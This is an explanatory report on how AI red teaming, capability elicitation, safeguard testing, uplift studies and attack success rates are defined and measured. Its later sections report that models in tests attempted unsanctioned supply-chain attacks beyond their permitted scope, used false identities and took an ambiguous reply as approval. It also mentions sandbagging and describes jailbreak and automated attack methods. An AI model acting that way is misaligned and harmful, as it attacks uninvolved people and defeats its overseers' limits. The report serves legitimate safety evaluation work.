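The five sets of instructions in their experiment came from exercises with human testers: Anthropic's crowdworker exercise, a Meta exercise on offensive language, a study of stereotypes at the Korean university KAIST, a cybersecurity exercise by the company Gray Swan, and a competition involving the UK's AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (to autonomy, physical and psychological) at three levels of precision, which produced the 45 versions. For physical harm, the broadest version named only physical harm, the middle one named loss of life, and the most precise also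 asked for instructions for making a particular poison.

The same language model then wrote 100 attacks for each version, and an existing program refined them. Of the 22,500 attacks on the target models, 20,812 produced usable results. Another model scored each reply from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success.

| Feature of the instructions | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Harm named broadly / at the middle level / precisely | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
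| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

The average differences between levels of precision are small, but the results vary across the three kinds of harm. The most precise instructions did best only for psychological harm. For autonomy and physical harm, attacks succeeded less often with each increase in precision. On one well-guarded model, GLM-5.2, the success rate for physical harm fell from 13.9 percent with the broadest instructions to about 5 percent with the others. Feffer and colleagues attribute this to the model refusing attacks that name a severe harm outright.

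The subject of the instructions also changed with their precision. Under autonomy, the middle level was loss of copyright, and the most precise level asked for a long passage from the novel *Snow Crash*. A lower success rate at the most precise level may be due to the models' resistance to reproducing that novel rather than to the precision of the instructions.

The finding about definitions is fairly weak evidence that telling testers what counts as harm may lead them to find less, which would support open-ended searching. The effect only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.042), and it did not appear for physical harm, where attacks succeeded 13.8 percent of the time with a definition and 13.3 percent without.

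Feffer and colleagues compared the two original sets that contained definitions, from Meta and the UK competition, with the three that didn't, rather than adding or removing definitions themselves. Something else about those two sets could therefore explain the difference. They acknowledge this problem, which also affects the result for examples. To explain the difference, they suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to copy, while a definition marks a boundary and may trigger a refusal.

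The choice of harm mattered nearly as much as the choice of target. In Feffer and colleagues' statistical model, a typical change in the kind of harm altered the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a change of target model. A low attack success rate may therefore reflect the instructions as well as the safety of the model. However, the statistical model explained only about 10 percent of the variation in outcomes. The main patterns held when they repeated the experiment with a leading commercial model, first as attacker and then as target.

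### Simulated attackers and real people

Researchers can give a simulated attacker 45 versions of the same instructions, and unlike a person, it will not get tired or remember the previous version. This makes the experiment good evidence that instructions can change the results when the attacker is a model, but Feffer and colleagues say that simulations cannot replace research with people.

Human testers would probably respond to definitions differently from attacking models. If definitions lower success by triggering refusals, the effect depends on safety training, which people don't have. Feffer and colleagues had to switch off the attacking model's reasoning because the model refused to take part with it on. People can also ask the organisers what they mean, or lose interest. Some know things from experience. KAIST's participants, for example, had lived with the stereotypes they were testing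 for.

Weidinger and colleagues' results suggest this experience matters more for recognising harmful answers than for provoking them. When participants attacked the chatbot with hate speech or stereotypes in mind, members of the targeted group did not succeed significantly more often than outsiders. When participants judged conversations about hate speech, members of the targeted group said the chatbot had broken the rule about half the time, compared with about 40 percent for outsiders. So a simulated attacker may be a reasonable substitute for a person when the task is to provoke harmful answers, but not when it is to recognise them.

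For the dispute about adversaries, the main limitation of Feffer and colleagues' experiment is that the simulated attacker was always attacking, with a goal and a score after each attempt. The experiment therefore doesn't show what ordinary users would find. Researchers could tell a model to play a worried mother instead, but it would produce the questions its training led it to predict from worried mothers.

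### Where each definition fails

The narrow definition is weakest if "adversary" means a hostile character that the tester plays. Testers would then have no reason to ask about a child's fever, and wouldn't notice if the model gave the adult dose. Defining red teaming by the tester's intent solves much of this problem, because a tester can try to cause harm with an innocent question. But testers can only try to cause failures they have some idea of, and people using a product for their own purposes will run into others.

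The broad definition has no obvious limit. If ordinary use counts as red teaming, so does a beta test, and it is hard to say why the first week of sales should not, as long as someone reads the complaints. Almost any product with customers would then have been red teamed, and a buyer or regulator would learn from the term only that people had used the product.

Intent seems the better criterion. It includes harmless-looking questions and excludes ordinary use, although it doesn't establish whether the failures testers looked for were worth finding. By this criterion, parents in the pharmacy chain's two-week trial are red teaming if they try to get dangerous answers and beta testing if they use the chatbot as they would at home. The beta testers may be more likely to discover that the chatbot gives the adult dose.

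## Measuring dangerous capabilities and testing safeguards

Testers may ask a model how to make a nerve agent for two different reasons. Capability elicitation tests whether the model could explain it at all, while *safeguard testing* measures how much effort a criminal would need to get the explanation from the public version. According to CSET, people often use "red teaming" and "capability elicitation" interchangeably. Someone who hears that red teaming found nothing alarming may therefore not know whether the model lacks the capability or has effective safeguards.

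### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a developer writes 100 questions that someone making a chemical weapon would need answered. The helpful-only version of its model answers 70 of them correctly. The released version answers 2 when a tester asks them directly. The developer then pays experts to attack the released version, and after 40 hours they have correct answers to 35.

As people use the term, the developer could truthfully write that "red teaming found" any of these three numbers, and its press office would probably choose the 2. The 70 measures what the model knows, which would matter if someone stole the weights and ran the model without its safeguards. Skilled people with a working week would get the 35, and a casual user without special skills would get the 2.

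The safeguards withhold 68 of the 70 answers from someone who merely asks, but only half of them from experts with 40 hours. Testers couldn't learn this from the released version alone, which is a good reason to test guarded and unguarded versions side by side, as CSET suggests.

Now suppose a second developer has a much weaker model, which answers only 5 of the 100 questions even without refusals.

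| | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only version | 70 | 5 |
| Released version, asked plainly | 2 | 2 |
| Released version, after 40 hours of expert attack | 35 | 5 |

The weak model's safeguards failed completely, because the experts got every answer it could give and it scored 5, the same as it would have scored without safeguards. The bottom row alone would make its safeguards look far better than the strong model's, since the experts got seven times as many answers out of the strong model. A low score on the weak model's released version therefore doesn't show whether its safeguards work.

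A weak model with poor safeguards may still be safer to release than a dangerous model with strong ones. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, distinguishes two arguments a developer might make for releasing a model. One is that the model isn't capable enough to pose an unacceptable risk even without safeguards. The other accepts that the model is dangerous and relies on safeguards to reduce the risk. A developer with a weak, poorly safeguarded model can make only the first argument, and a developer with a dangerous, well-safeguarded model can make only the second. If both say only that they red teamed their models, a customer can't tell which argument each is making.

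The example also creates a problem for definitions that require the tester to intend to make a system fail. A helpful-only model is supposed to answer, so when it explains how to make a nerve agent, it is working as designed. The tester who got the 70 was helping the model do as well as it could. Under an intent-based definition, only the attempts on the released version were red teaming, although developers and journalists commonly use the term for both kinds of test.

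### How testers look for the most a model can do

Before testing a model's capabilities, testers choose which version to use. When a model gives no useful answer, it may lack the knowledge or be refusing to share it, and using a helpful-only version removes most of that doubt. Testers who don't have one must get past the refusals first, which is presumably why Anthropic's biology experts learned to jailbreak its model in 2023.

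Outside testers often get a model with only some of its safeguards removed. Developers commonly run *classifiers*, separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests or answers. AISI has said that developers let it switch off their cyber classifiers because it is a trusted testing partner, and that it does this to elicit a model's underlying capabilities. But switching off a classifier doesn't undo the model's own training, so the model may still refuse.

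Testers also have to decide how much help to give the model. They may let it run programs, reword their instructions after studying its mistakes, or build *scaffolding*, software around the model that helps it plan and keep track of a long task. They may also allow several attempts. If a model solves a problem one time in ten, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of twelve succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72 percent. The same model would therefore score 10 percent if the developer reports single attempts and about 72 percent if it counts the best of twelve.

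Which number to report depends on the attacker. A criminal who can check whether an answer works will keep trying, so the best-of-twelve result describes him better. The 10 percent figure is closer for someone who has only one chance or can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from advanced technology, compared how eight developers reported their elicitation methods, using the requirement in the European Union's code of practice as its standard. The models were all released by late 2025, so the comparison describes reporting practice at that time. For five of the developers (Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud) the entry is simply "Not Mentioned". The other three reported the following, where "weapons" means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones:

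| Method | Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | OpenAI, GPT-5 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | Five, on long virology questions | Twelve, on hacking challenges and simulated networks | 10 to 50, on cyber tests |
| Tools | Weapons and cyber tests | Cyber tests | Cyber tests |
| Scaffolding | Cyber tests | Yes, but without saying where | Cyber, AI research and deception tests |
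| Improved prompts | Weapons tests | Yes, but without saying where | Weapons and cyber tests |
| Helpful-only version | Weapons tests | Yes, but without saying where | None listed |

A developer may elicit carefully without reporting it, so "Not Mentioned" doesn't establish that the other five did nothing. But without an account of the method, a low score could mean either that the model can't do the task or that the testers didn't try very hard. The table also shows that the three developers who did report their methods are hard to compare, since five attempts at a virology question and fifty at a cyber test are very different amounts of effort.

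Testers also have to decide when to end a test. For agents, the limit is often a number of *tokens*, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI had several models attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, and some runs used up to 100 million tokens. The models were still making progress as the limit rose, so their scores depended partly on where AISI set it. AISI later reported that raising such limits changes how capable a model appears, how difficult a task it can solve, and how fast the field seems to be advancing.

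Chance also affects the results when there are few runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed all 32 steps in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, so a single run would most likely have ended in failure.

For these reasons, a null result in a capability test shows only that this version of the model didn't do the task with these tools and this budget, not that the model can't do it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* adds a less familiar possibility, that a model may "sandbag", or deliberately perform below its ability during a test. A success is easier to interpret because it shows that the model can do the task, at least under those conditions.

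The conditions can be generous, however, as AISI found in December 2026 with its hardest simulated network, Zero Energy. The task was to take control of a fictional company's research systems. Unlike in earlier simulations, AISI hadn't planted a route for the attacker to find. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run as $168, for 15.4 hours of work and 73.1 million tokens.

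Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI called these results a minimum and said the models' real capabilities were probably greater. Better scaffolding, a larger budget or a human guiding the model might have helped. But the test was easier than AISI intended. A configuration error let the models reach internal systems from the start, one of Windows' security features was off for technical reasons, and no security staff were watching for intruders. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards. The results therefore set a minimum only for what the models can do on that network, not for what a criminal could do to a real company with the public version. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre likewise warned against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

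### How testers measure safeguards

Safeguard testers instead start with the version the public will use, or a close copy of it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) sets out a procedure for a hypothetical developer whose helpful-only model has already proved dangerous.

Specialists in the relevant threat first write harmful requests that represent what a malicious user would need. A red team then tries to get the model to fulfil them, in any order and with any wording. A grader scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 0 means no help and 1 means as much help as the helpful-only version gives. The safeguard test therefore also measures capability, because a jailbreak that produces a confused or useless answer gets a low score even if the model has stopped refusing.

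The result is a curve for each red teamer, plotting the requests fulfilled against the time spent getting past the safeguards. In the invented example, 35 answers after 40 hours would be one point on the curve. The rest of the curve matters a good deal because it shows how the experts reached that point. They may have got roughly one answer an hour, or they may have got nothing for 39 hours and then found a trick that got half the questions answered. If that trick leaked, other people could use it without spending 39 hours finding it.

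Clymer and colleagues handle banned accounts separately because a red team that keeps losing its accounts spends less time looking for weaknesses and produces erratic results. In the main test, the developer doesn't ban the red teamers but tells them when it would have, and adds time to their totals. The amount added depends on how long it takes a different team to get a new account past the identity checks.

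The choice of attackers matters as much as the procedure. Clymer and colleagues are concerned with a *novice*, someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. They want red teamers who are more competent on average than a novice, with comparable resources and good reason to try hard. If such people need 200 hours, a novice will probably need at least as long. The same result would be much less reassuring if the red teamers were unmotivated contractors on a flat fee.

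Unlike a null result in a capability test, a null result here indicates how much effort an attack requires. If the red team fails to get past the safeguards in 40 hours, then doing so takes people like them more than 40 hours. That can be good news even if the safeguards are breakable, because they only have to require more effort than an attacker is willing to spend. But the result goes out of date, because more people attack a model after its release than before it, and they share what they find. Clymer and colleagues therefore call for the developer to keep testing and respond before the estimated risk passes its limit.

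AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* gives developers similar advice in five steps. They state what the safeguards must prevent and who might attack them, describe the safeguards they plan to use, collect evidence that these are sufficient, plan regular reassessments, and then decide whether the evidence and the plan justify their claim. Red teaming is one of several kinds of evidence in the third step, so it isn't a complete safeguard evaluation by itself. Other kinds include stored sets of test prompts and automated attacks. AISI wants third parties either to gather the evidence or to review it. The guidance doesn't cover protection against theft of the model, so a developer could follow it fully and still have the version that answers 70 questions stolen.

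AISI measures safeguards by recording how long its testers take to find a *universal jailbreak*, a method that works on almost any request. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 release from the UK's science ministry, says that this time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold increase. AISI still found some way to bypass every system it had tested.

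A forty-fold rise from ten minutes is still less than seven hours, which wouldn't deter many people planning a serious attack if they were as skilled as AISI's testers. Most aren't, and the figure doesn't show how long a novice would take or what an attacker would gain by succeeding. According to the same release, models' success on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9 percent in 2023 to around 50 percent in 2025. People therefore had to work harder to misuse the models, but the models were more useful to those who succeeded, so neither trend alone shows whether the public was safer.

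### AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026

Tests run with safeguards off can reveal what a model does without being asked, even when testers intend to measure only its capabilities. In July 2026, AISI was running cyber tests to find out what models could do, with classifiers off and internet access on. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) describes how, during these tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted an unprompted *supply-chain attack*, which means tampering with software that a target relies on, against real people who had nothing to do with the test.

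AISI then built a test for this behaviour. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 scenarios in which a model must solve a hacking challenge on a named target. Most runs began with notes listing failed earlier attempts. The instructions listed the networks the model was allowed to attack. The internet was not among them, but internet access appeared to be on by mistake. The model actually had no network access, because another AI model was simulating the computers' replies. The researchers ran each scenario five times, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers turned off.

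GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside software project in 29 percent of runs, compared with 6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 never did, though it faced a smaller set of scenarios. GPT-6 Astra invented false identities and made harmless contributions to win a developer's trust before sending the malicious code.

Souly and colleagues call their work "alignment testing", meaning a test of whether a model does what the people in charge of it want. The percentages don't measure GPT-6 Astra's maximum hacking ability, since a model that knew exactly how to carry out a supply-chain attack but never chose to would have scored zero. Ability did affect the results, because many runs ended with the model stuck on a simulated CAPTCHA, so Souly and colleagues call their rates a lower bound. The percentages don't measure OpenAI's safeguards either, since the relevant ones were off.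 Souly and colleagues think those safeguards would probably have blocked much of the behaviour. AISI nevertheless lists the results on its blog under the heading "Red Team".

The researchers added one sentence to the instructions for the ten scenarios that had provoked the most attacks, saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Attempts to deliver malicious code fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Help Net Security's headline, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), best fits those four runs, but the article's main figure, 29.2 percent, comes from the runs without the added sentence.

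In the same ten scenarios, without that sentence, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission to do something specific in 82 percent of runs. An automatic reply always told it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44 percent of runs it took this as approval. The model may have used the reply as an excuse, or the reply may have been badly ambiguous. This reply is standard in tests of this kind, so other results may have the same problem.

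The main uncertainty is whether GPT-6 Astra believed that any of this was real. It often remarked on flaws in the simulation and sometimes gave them as its reason for going ahead. Souly and colleagues can't say how much of the increase over earlier models this suspicion explains. They still find the behaviour concerning because the model attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real, and because it broke the rules of the exercise whether or not the targets existed. The rule-breaking is convincing evidence of disobedience, but it doesn't show how often the model would attack someone it was sure was real.

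A newspaper could defend every word of the sentence "UK red teaming found GPT-6 Astra launching cyberattacks in 29 percent of tests", but readers would probably mistake it for a claim about the product they can buy or about how good the model is at hacking.

### Whether the answer would help anyone

None of the numbers so far shows whether the model made anyone more dangerous. In the invented example, all 35 answers might be in a library book. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* criticizes red teaming for usually stopping at the harmful text without checking for this effect.

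The objection is strongest against exercises that only hunt for harmful text. It applies less to Anthropic's 2023 biology work, which didn't treat one alarming answer as enough to cause harm, or to Clymer and colleagues' procedure, in which the red team continues after its first success. But even those approaches need a way to find out what the model adds. CSET similarly points out that how much a model helps a cyberattacker depends on the attacker's skill, how he uses the model and the network he is attacking, and that a test of the model alone leaves out the network.

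*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes uplift studies with at least three conditions. Some participants do a task with ordinary tools such as web search, others do it with the model as well, and the model also does it alone. The main result is a ratio:

U = performance of people with the model ÷ performance of people without it

A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference. The model's score alone helps explain a higher ratio. Suppose people score 20 by themselves, the model scores 60 alone, and the two together also score 60. The ratio is 60/20, or 3, but the people did little more than pass on the model's answer. If the two score 90 together, both contributed.

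The ratio can mislead because it leaves out the starting point. A model that raises the chance of success from 2 to 5 percent has the same ratio as one that raises it from 30 to 75 percent. If nobody succeeds without the model but some succeed with it, the ratio is infinite, and the paper would treat this as a sign that the model has given people an entirely new ability. In a small study, though, an infinite ratio could easily be due to luck. Even if one person in ten could do the task unaided, a group of eight would include no such person about 43 percent of the time.

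Groups that small are common. The paper's list of published studies includes one by Anthropic with eight people per condition and another with ten. OpenAI had 25 per condition in a study of research tasks for creating biological threats, and found a ratio of 1.15, which was not statistically significant. In an experiment on planning biological attacks, 15 teams did slightly worse with a model than without, with a ratio of 0.94, also not significant. A small study can easily miss a real effect, so results like these don't show that a model is harmless, though they are sometimes taken to. The paper therefore recommends studies large enough to have a 95 percent chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would be worrying, and gives a fivefold increase as an example.

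Anthropic's studies of drafting plans to acquire biological weapons produced higher ratios. One, published with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, found a significant uplift of 2.1. A later one found a significant uplift of 2.5 for Claude Opus 4, but only 1.5 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was not significant. Because a model's measured uplift can vary this much between studies, it's hard to base a release decision on a single ratio.

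Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use a safer task that resembles part of the work, such as planning or a harmless laboratory procedure. It is uncertain whether success at the substitute predicts success at the real task, and nobody can run the experiment that would settle it.

The usual objection to requiring uplift studies is that they are too slow and expensive to do for every model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* largely concedes this, saying that large human studies can take months while models advance weekly, and that requiring one at every stage could halt the whole process. Automated tests are much easier to repeat. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, according to Engadget, but can now test the next model on it for a few hundred dollars per run, whereas an uplift study needs new volunteers for each model.

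The paper proposes estimating uplift from benchmark scores. Researchers would fit a statistical model to past studies, use it to predict each new AI model's uplift from its scores, and run human trials only as spot checks or when the predicted uplift was too high. This might work eventually, but the list of studies currently contains only nine ratios, from five studies of several different tasks, which is far too little data to fit such a model with any confidence.

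Clymer and colleagues offer a cheaper substitute. Experts estimate how long a novice would need to cause serious harm without the AI model, how long with a helpful-only version, and how many people would be willing to spend that long. The developer then adds the time the red team needed to get past the safeguards. If the model would save a novice three weeks but take four to jailbreak, using it would save no time overall. The calculation is quick to repeat whenever the safeguards change, and it connects the capability test to the safeguard test, which a count of harmful answers can't do. But it's only as good as the experts' guesses about people willing to cause serious harm, who are rare and hard to survey.

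How much a human study adds also depends on the danger. In Zero Energy the models did the whole job themselves, and AISI didn't measure how much they would help a human attacker. When an attack needs no skilled person, evaluators can learn much of what they need from the model's performance alone. Making a biological weapon still requires someone to work in a laboratory, and a correct answer from a model may be of little use to a person with no laboratory experience. DSIT's release says that AI systems were already helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they couldn't have done before.

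## Whether benchmarks and automated attacks count as red teaming

Companies and researchers use the term "red teaming" for three kinds of testing: running a stored list of prompts on a new model, which can take an afternoon; having another AI model attack it, which can produce thousands more prompts overnight; and having people improvise attacks, which may take weeks. Automated methods dominate the research, accounting for 190 of the 228 works that Feffer and colleagues reviewed. Whether an automated method counts as red teaming depends largely on how much it adapts to the model being tested.

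### From a stored list to an improvising person

Suppose testers want to know whether the pharmacy's chatbot will reveal a stranger's prescriptions. The least adaptive method is a fixed prompt set. The testers send 50 stored messages asking for other people's records and count the replies that contain a record. The chatbot's replies don't affect later messages, and a rival pharmacy's chatbot would get the same 50.

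The testers could instead have a language model write the messages, as Perez and colleagues did in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), the work behind the Google DeepMind exercise that produced about 500,000 questions. Machine-written test cases are cheaper than human ones, so testers can use far more of them. But if the writing model isn't given the chatbot's replies, its questions are no better suited to that chatbot than a stored list would be, and saving them creates such a list.

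An attacker model that refines its prompts reads the chatbot's replies. When the chatbot refuses, the attacker looks for the reason in the refusal and changes its next message accordingly. Two chatbots would therefore receive different messages after the first one.

A person can do this too, and can also change the objective. A tester trying to get prescriptions from a chatbot might notice that it has told her to double a dose, and spend the rest of the day testing its advice on doses. An attacker model with a fixed goal would count the same reply as another failed attempt to get prescriptions.

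So both the wording of an attack and its goal can adapt. Automation has become good at adapting the wording.

### How an automated attack works

Most automated attacks that learn from replies share one structure, according to *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (Kang, Rawls and colleagues, 2026). An *attacker*, usually a language model, receives a goal and writes an attempt. The *target* responds, which for an agent may mean taking an action such as looking up a record. A *judge* decides whether the attempt achieved the goal. If it didn't, the attacker gets *feedback* on what went wrong and tries again, until it succeeds or runs out of attempts.

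Kang and colleagues tested which model should write the feedback. They attacked agents built on models such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in simulated workplaces, including a telecoms company and a customer database. Their judge inspected the simulated system afterwards and counted an attack as successful only if the agent had done the harmful thing, not if it had merely given an alarming reply. Attacks achieved 57.3 percent of their goals when a separate model explained each failure, and 63.2 percent when the target explained its own failures, probably because it still had the instructions and observations that had shaped its behaviour. When the target also had to write the next attack on itself, the rate fell to 46.2 percent, partly because it often refused.

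This resembles what a human attacker does after a refusal. A program has no intentions in the ordinary sense, but the people who give it a goal want the target to fail, which satisfies a definition based on the tester's intent. The same definition would also include a stored list of prompts if it was written to provoke failures. To exclude stored lists, the definition must also require that red teaming adapt to its target.

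### The case for calling a fixed set a benchmark

Microsoft's red team insists on that condition. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., 2025) lists "AI red teaming is not safety benchmarking" as one of its eight lessons. The main reason it gives is that a benchmark measures kinds of harm that people already had in mind when they wrote it, so it misses those nobody had thought of yet. As models became more persuasive, for example, the team began to ask what a scammer could do with one. They jailbroke a model and connected it to speech software, creating an automated caller that could try to scam people.

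The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise describes adaptation to the specific system as a key advantage of red teaming over benchmarks, and the European Union's code of practice lists benchmarks separately from red teaming. A benchmark's fixed questions can also get into a later model's training data, in which case a better score may mean only that the model has seen them before.

A fixed list of prompts can establish less about rare harms than about common ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works this out for a list of 520 prompts. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts has a 59 percent chance of getting through all 520 without a failure (0.999⁵²⁰). A model that does so half as often has a 77 percent chance, so a perfect score barely helps to tell the two apart. If the two models instead gave harmful answers once in 100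 and once in 200 prompts, their chances would be about 0.5 and 7 percent, and a perfect score would be fairly strong evidence that the model was the safer one.

Kaur therefore defends benchmarks for common harms but not for rare, catastrophic ones, where an attack that better distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones would be more useful. Kaur supposes a campaign that succeeds 90 percent of the time against an unsafe model and 10 percent against a safe one. If the harm to rule out occurs once in 1,000 prompts, one failure of this campaign is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 harmless answers to a fixed list of prompts. But even a campaign that adapts to its target provides no evidence of whether the model is safe if it breaks safe and unsafe models equally often, however high its success rate.

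Microsoft's own practice complicates the distinction. In one operation, the team tested an image generator for gender bias. They wrote prompts about people such as a secretary and a boss without giving their gender, sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. They did not adjust this procedure in response to the generator's output. Bullwinkel and colleagues would presumably answer that they chose the prompts for that product, and they do describe tailoring tests to particular applications as part of red teaming.

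That is a fair reply, since a tester can adapt to a target before sending the first message. It does mean the same prompts could be red teaming against one generator and a benchmark when another team sends them unchanged to a different one. This is odd but seems tolerable, because the second team would know less about whether the prompts suited its product.

### AdvBench and HarmBench

AdvBench, a dataset published in 2023, shows how the terms "red teaming" and "benchmark" became mixed. It is a collection of harmful requests (520, according to Kaur) that researchers use to test jailbreaks. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* includes it in a table of major red teaming datasets and later calls it a widely used benchmark.

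This makes sense on the study's own terms, because it classifies datasets by their content. Benchmark datasets test factual accuracy or how well a model does a task, whereas red teaming datasets try to provoke failures. By that definition, a fixed list of questions is a red teaming dataset if the questions are hostile enough. But benchmarks for harmful behaviour now exist too, including the MLCommons benchmark for jailbreaks. Classifying by content would count those as red teaming, so the study's distinction between benchmarks and red teaming would disappear.

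HarmBench (Mazeika and colleagues, 2024) is harder to classify. Its subtitle calls it a framework for automated red teaming, and *AMT-X* (2026), a paper on automated attacks, describes it as a standard way of evaluating 18 attack methods against 33 models. It is best described as a benchmark *for* red teaming methods, because an attack method can adapt to its target even when the goals come from a list. Researchers who run an adaptive attack on HarmBench's goals are doing automated red teaming, but if they only paste in its harmful requests, they are running a benchmark.

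### How researchers build red teaming datasets

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* suggests that people who make or use these datasets don't always choose their contents carefully. The researchers searched for "red teaming" on two sites for sharing datasets and papers, and found 107 suitable practitioners. They ranked them by downloads, citations and similar signs of influence, invited 76, and interviewed 22 for 40 to 60 minutes each. Of those interviewed, twelve had created datasets and ten had reused existing ones.

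The study used search terms to recruit people who had published or worked with something labelled red teaming. Most were at universities and only three worked in industry, so the interviews are good evidence of how researchers make such datasets but weak evidence of what a company's internal red team does.

The interviewees reused earlier datasets, wrote new ones, or collected conversations between people and models. Those who reused a dataset generally adopted its definition of harm and seldom questioned it. One interviewee, however, removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench because he disagreed with the labels. Another, sampling from AdvBench, favoured requests about illegal acts over requests for fake news about celebrities because he thought them more serious. These choices determined what later tests could find, but a reader would see only a success rate.

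One interviewee also complained that many AdvBench prompts differed only superficially, and another said that BeaverTails, a dataset with more than 100 labelled harmful actions, mostly reworded the same ones. This repetition weakens the evidence from a perfect score, because Kaur's calculation assumes roughly independent tests. A model that refuses one request for burglary advice will probably refuse the next nine, so those nine refusals add little evidence.

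Nineteen of the 22 interviewees worked only with single messages, which leaves out attacks that develop over a conversation. One of the other three described a request that a model refuses when asked outright but fulfils after several innocent-looking turns. A fixed list can store such a conversation, but a new model's replies may differ from the stored ones, and then the attacker's next message no longer makes sense.

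None of the interviewees had worked with experts from outside computer science on red teaming. One admitted that judging instructions for making poison gas would require a professional. So a dataset can be labeled "red teaming" even if nobody who understood the danger checked its questions or answers.

### Why people count automated methods anyway

Defenders of automation usually argue that it allows broader testing. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* defines red teaming as "using people or AI" to explore a new system's risks in a structured way, and says that the company uses manual, automated and mixed methods. Microsoft's team had tested more than 100 products by October 2024 and found that it could no longer do everything by hand. It built PyRIT, a free software toolkit that combines stored prompts with automated attacks and programs that score the replies. Repeating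 an attack many times also helps to estimate how often it works, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues still want people involved. In their experience, an AI judge can recognise hate speech but is less reliable on medicine or weapons. They also had testers play a user who was grieving or thinking of self-harm, to see whether the chatbot's reply might make things worse. Even in the works Feffer and colleagues class as manual, people sometimes evaluate results rather than write the prompts.

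Coverage is a good reason to automate attacks, but it doesn't settle whether they count as red teaming. It seems more important whether anyone changes the prompts in response to the target than who wrote them. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) contrasts red teaming with static benchmarks, then defines one form of red teaming as automatically generating adversarial prompts or test cases at scale. Under that definition, a program could write 10,000 prompts without seeing a single reply, and running them would be automated red teaming. If a person had written the same prompts, they would look very much like a static benchmark.

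A different defence is that benchmarks often grow out of red teaming. Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024), as quoted by Chouldechova and colleagues, calls red teaming a "qualitative approach" that can be "a precursor to building automated, quantitative evaluation methods". VentureBeat's *Anthropic's AI red team methods a needed first step* quotes the company on an iterative process that leads from red teaming to automated evaluation. For example, an expert might spend a week with a model and find a way to get dangerous chemistry information from it. Her colleagues could then write a few hundred similar questions and automate the scoring, so that they can test every later version without her.

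This is sensible engineering, and Anthropic says that its outside experts help to design new evaluations as well as test its models. But the word "precursor" implies two separate stages, so Anthropic's description supports using a different name for each. The stored questions check whether a later model still has a weakness that somebody found in an earlier one. If a developer runs only last year's questions on this year's model, it has red teamed the earlier model but not the new one.

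There is an incentive to blur the stages. Fortune's *Anthropic calls for AI red teaming to be standardized* (2024) reports Anthropic's view that open-ended exercises with the public offer more breadth than depth. Automated tests also offer breadth, but they cost much less and produce a numerical result.

### What an attack success rate counts

That number is usually the attack success rate. In a January 2026 paper on when such rates can be compared, Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name is misleading, because researchers mostly report the share of *goals* achieved, not the share of attacks that worked. A goal might be getting help with a phishing website, and researchers may make one attempt at it or several hundred.

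The number of attempts matters as much here as in capability tests. If each attempt has a 2 percent chance of working and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent.

Suppose testers have 50 forbidden goals for a pharmacy chatbot and 100 ways of wording a request. They try every combination once, for a total of 5,000 attempts. One chatbot has a 2 percent chance of complying on any attempt. Another always complies on one goal and never on the other 49.

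| Counting rule | Evenly leaky chatbot | Chatbot with one hole |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all attempts that worked | about 2% | 2% |
| Share of goals achieved by the single best wording | about 8% | 2% |
| Share of goals achieved at least once | about 87% | 2% |

The 8 percent comes from luck, because the most successful of 100 equally good wordings will usually beat their average. The two chatbots look equally safe under the first rule, but one looks more than forty times worse under the last. Published papers have used versions of all three rules, and Chouldechova and colleagues found that many don't say clearly which one they used.

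### When two rates can be compared

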